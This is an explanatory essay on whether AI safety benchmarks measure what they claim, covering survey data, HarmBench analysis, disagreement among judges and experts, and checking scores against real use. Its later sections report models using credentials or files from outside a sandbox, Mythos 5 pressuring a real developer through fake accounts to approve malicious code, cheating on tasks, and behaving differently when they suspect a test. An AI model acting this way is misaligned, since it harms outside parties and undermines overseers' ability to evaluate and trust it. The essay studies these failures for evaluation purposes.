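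In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. In 68% of them, the model gets a single message and gives a single answer. In 79%, the main or only result is a pass-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Most of the 210 benchmarks therefore leave out the magnitude of consequences, which is one of the two parts of NIST's definition of risk.

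Tests that use only single messages can miss important changes in how a model behaves in longer conversations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single messages than its predecessor, mainly on illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, a decline that the single-message score would not have shown.

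In their survey, Yu and colleagues object mainly that developers have not calibrated the scores against real-world events. A toxicity score, for example, usually reflects only an automated judge's verdict, so halving it does not necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm. They did not test whether the scores predict harm, but they show that benchmark designers have rarely tried to test this either. Rismani and colleagues found the same for measures of responsible AI.

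### Whether one score measures one thing

An uncalibrated score can be useful if it measures a single property, because a higher score then means more of that property. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores measure one such property, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, using results from HELM Safety, a public comparison of language models run at Stanford University. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure refusal. On three, models passed 92% to 94% of the prompts on average, which leaves too little variation to tell the models apart. The fourth, HarmBench, had a pass rate of 67%.

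The analysis covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench prompts. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the chance that a model passes a prompt is

P(pass) = σ(*a* × (*θ* − *b*)).

Here *θ* is the model's tendency to refuse, *b* is the difficulty of the prompt and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates models. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model with *θ* = 1 has an 88% chance of passing a prompt with *b* = 0 and *a* = 2, and a 50% chance if *b* = 1 instead.

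If HarmBench measures one property, a single *θ* per model should predict the results about as well as several. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted different versions of the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. The best version with one *θ* gave the hidden results a typical probability of about 72%. Another version used three values of *θ* per model, for direct requests, requests inside a longer text and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. It gave the hidden results a typical probability of about 77% and did better in all five repetitions. Both percentages are calculated from the published prediction errors.

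The 100 copyright prompts are the main reason HarmBench measures more than one thing. Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on whether it memorised the lyric, which has little to do with its tendency to refuse. With the copyright prompts included, moving from one *θ* to three in the formula above cut the prediction error from 0.470 to 0.258. Without them, moving from one to two cut it only from 0.293 to 0.278. HarmBench would come much closer to measuring one thing if its copyright results were reported separately.

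The audit also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If the score measures only refusal, two models with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whoever built them. But on 13 prompts, the likelihood of passing differed by developer. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each of the three kinds of prompt, only one prompt still showed a difference. Anyone who compared the two companies by the single score could therefore have mistaken a difference in the mix of prompts for a difference in safety. However, the groups are small, and the narrower matching may have hidden real differences between the developers.

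### What the judge adds

Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the effect of the prompts from that of the judge. They took five benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of large AI companies. They then had 13 open models answer every set of prompts and scored every answer with all five judging procedures, which gave 25 combinations. For the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the same answers produced these results:

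| Scoring procedure | What counts against an answer | Share rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | It gives some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | It is specific and convincing and does not refuse | about 45% |
| HarmEval | It raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | It largely complies with a request that breaks the policy | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | It contains specific harmful details | about 12% |

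Across all combinations, changing the judging procedure shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The typical spread (median standard deviation) was 15.5 percentage points when the judging procedure varied and 9.9 when the prompts varied. The difference is borderline statistically significant, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive.

The safest and least safe models ranked mostly the same under strict and lenient judges. Gemma 2, for instance, was always among the three safest. Models in the middle changed rank more, and the rank of one model adapted for finance ranged over nine positions. A buyer is more likely to need a benchmark to choose between models in the middle than to tell the best from the worst.

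Model rankings also differed between benchmarks more for some harms than for others. If "privacy" means the same thing in two benchmarks, models that do badly on privacy in one should do badly in the other. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Between benchmarks, the correlation was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. Privacy rankings were closer to the same benchmark's rankings on other harms, with a correlation of 0.69, than to another benchmark's privacy rankings. The same was true of hate and political campaigning.

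The starting models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the numbers may not hold for the largest models. But the judging procedures do not depend on model size, and a developer allowed to choose its own procedure can pick one that gives its model a better score.

### How far psychiatrists agree about safety

Expert ratings might provide a standard for the judge's verdicts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight points, including how severe and how likely any harm would be.

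The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Ratings vary partly because some answers really are better than others and partly because raters differ. The ICC is the first part as a share of the total:

ICC = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation from raters and error).

If all three psychiatrists give one answer a 5 and another a 2, the ICC is 1. If one psychiatrist gives both answers a 5 and another gives both a 2, the ICC is 0, because the ratings contain no information about which answer is better. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

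The eight intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The ICC for severity of harm was 0.186, so less than a fifth of the variation in the severity ratings came from differences between the answers. Averaging the ratings of three psychiatrists raised the ICC for severity to 0.41. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take about 18 psychiatrists to reach 0.80.

However, the psychiatrists did not disagree widely on every point. The ICC also falls when there are few real differences to detect, and one psychiatrist's severity ratings averaged 4.73 out of 5, which left little room for variation. Ratings on suicide, where disagreement was among the highest, differed from their average by about 0.6 points, compared with 0.46 for attention disorders.

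The experts applied different standards on other points. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for how clearly the model stated its limits, because almost none reminded users that they were talking to an AI. Of the 170 answers that a colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds.

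*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, August 2026) proposes a minimum agreement of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a model is released. Where experts cannot reach that level, Caban argues, the evaluator should define the property better rather than lower the threshold. In a hand-picked sample of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement.

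A tighter definition seems to help raters agree. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide, with narrower questions in a fixed order. Clinicians who used it agreed with each other at 0.77. Four language models acting as judges agreed at 0.78, according to *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026). These figures are not directly comparable with the ICCs above because the conversations and rating scale were different. When GPT-4o, one of the judges, disagreed with the clinicians, the most common pattern was a rating of best practice from the clinicians and high potential for harm from GPT-4o.

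Judges can also agree and still be wrong. Caban gives the example of a program that grades answers to "What is the capital of France?" by marking any answer that contains "Paris" as correct. It would consistently mark "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as correct.

### Scores that rise with ability

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, found that models' scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with their general ability, according to a summary by Khan and Hadfield-Menell. A developer could therefore present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety.

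On one interpretation, safety benchmarks measure general ability. A model must understand a question to answer it truthfully, and understand a request to notice that it is harmful, so a more capable model scores higher even if nobody has worked on its safety. If the correlation between ability and safety scores were 0.9, ability would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores, and a safety score would add little to what an ordinary ability test measures.

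The other interpretation of the correlation is that greater ability makes models safer. For example, a model that knows more medicine gives fewer people dangerous advice by mistake. The safety score would then be redundant but not misleading.

Both readings can be true, each for a different kind of harm. Ability should reduce harm from mistakes, but it can increase harm from misuse. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 might help design a weapon that GPT-2 could not help with, even if GPT-5 rarely agrees to help. The correlation doesn't show which reading is right, because neither score measures harm. Researchers could find out by comparing models of equal ability to see whether those with better safety scores cause fewer incidents.

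In more recent models, too, safety scores do not always improve with capability. Claude Opus 5.5 was better than its predecessor at coding and science, but it did worse on some safety tests.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the suspicion of being tested

Developers of models that act on their own have to know not only whether a model refuses bad requests, but also whether it stays within its limits when nobody has asked it to break them. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions that found none on abilities such as evading human oversight. Companies and governments therefore build their own tests, in which a model works in a simulated setting where it could misbehave.

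Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but has different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In one test, Mythos 5.2 ran in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) that the testers had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

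In this test, the newer model overstepped its limits about 13 times less often than the older one. Its 3.1% rate is not a prediction for real sessions, because the testers created the opportunity on purpose and it will not arise in the same form in most users' systems.

Comparing two models' scores depends on both models treating the test alike. Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

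The 96% means that AISI had almost no observations of the model in which this possibility did not come up. It does not show that the model behaved differently as a result, since a model can consider the possibility and carry on as before. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a figure from Anthropic that comes closer to measuring this. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge with access to signals from inside the model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the published results do not show how much the choices changed or in which direction.

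Suppose Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios. Its overall violation rate of 3.1% would then be consistent with a rate anywhere from 0% to about 78% in the scenarios where it suspected nothing. The rate would be 0% if no violations happened in those scenarios, and about 78% if all of them did.

A small outside experiment suggests that suspicion of being tested explains some of the improvement, but not all of it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving the model a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). If suspicion reduced violations in the sandbox by the same factor of about five, Fable 5.2's rate without suspicion would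 be about 13%. That is a third of Mythos 5's 39%, so much of the improvement would still be real. But this estimate rests on a single task and a few days' work, and Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the extra line, in which case the true effect of suspicion is larger.

Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

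In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The investigators advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the setting as unreal.

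Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test (XenoSpectrum, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*). The same problem affects Chinese models, which went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months (Chow, June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*).

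### Checking scores against real use

Data from ordinary use can at least show how often a weakness would matter. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Applied to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, the formula gives these results:

| Kind of request | Refused on the benchmark | Requests per 100,000 queries | Not refused, per 100,000 queries |
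|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

The last column is recalculated because the survey's published results for violence and sexual content do not follow from its formula. Refusal rates that look fairly similar lead to exposures that differ by a factor of about 800. The method assumes that real requests are as easy to recognise as the benchmark's. It also ignores severity, although one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than 900 about sex.

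The survey also includes a trial benchmark that combines failure rates with severity and the number of users. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the required standard in 12.5% of their answers to messages from American teenagers about suicide attempts that led to injury. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6, mainly because the calculation assigns ChatGPT 59% of the relevant use and Claude 3%. The estimate relies on survey data and assumptions and does not count teenagers who came to harm.

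Developers can also search their records for misbehaviour that tests did not predict. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One partner had built all the tests, and a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including tests, training runs and activity logs. An automated filter passed 9.2 million of them to Claude, whose review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

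Four cases in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, while the AISI test produced nine cases in 43 runs. Neither figure is the rate at which Claude misbehaves. Nearly all of the transcripts probably offered no chance to break into anything, whereas every run of the AISI test involved hacking with an open internet connection. We can compare a predicted rate with an observed rate only if both count the same kind of opportunity.

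In September 2026, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August had already listed the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Ratings such as "low" are hard to check because almost any record of events is compatible with them.

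A numerical prediction of how often a model will misbehave could be proved wrong after release. To make the prediction, a developer could run the new model on a random sample of past conversations and count how often it misbehaves. Using past conversations should also make the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested. After release, the developer would use the same judge to count the same behaviour in live use. If the predicted rate were one in 10,000, a million live conversations should contain about 100 cases, give or take 20, so a doubling would be obvious.

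The judge is the weak point of this plan. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms alongside the 100 real cases. People would have to read all 1,100 to find the real ones, and they might disagree on subjects such as suicide.
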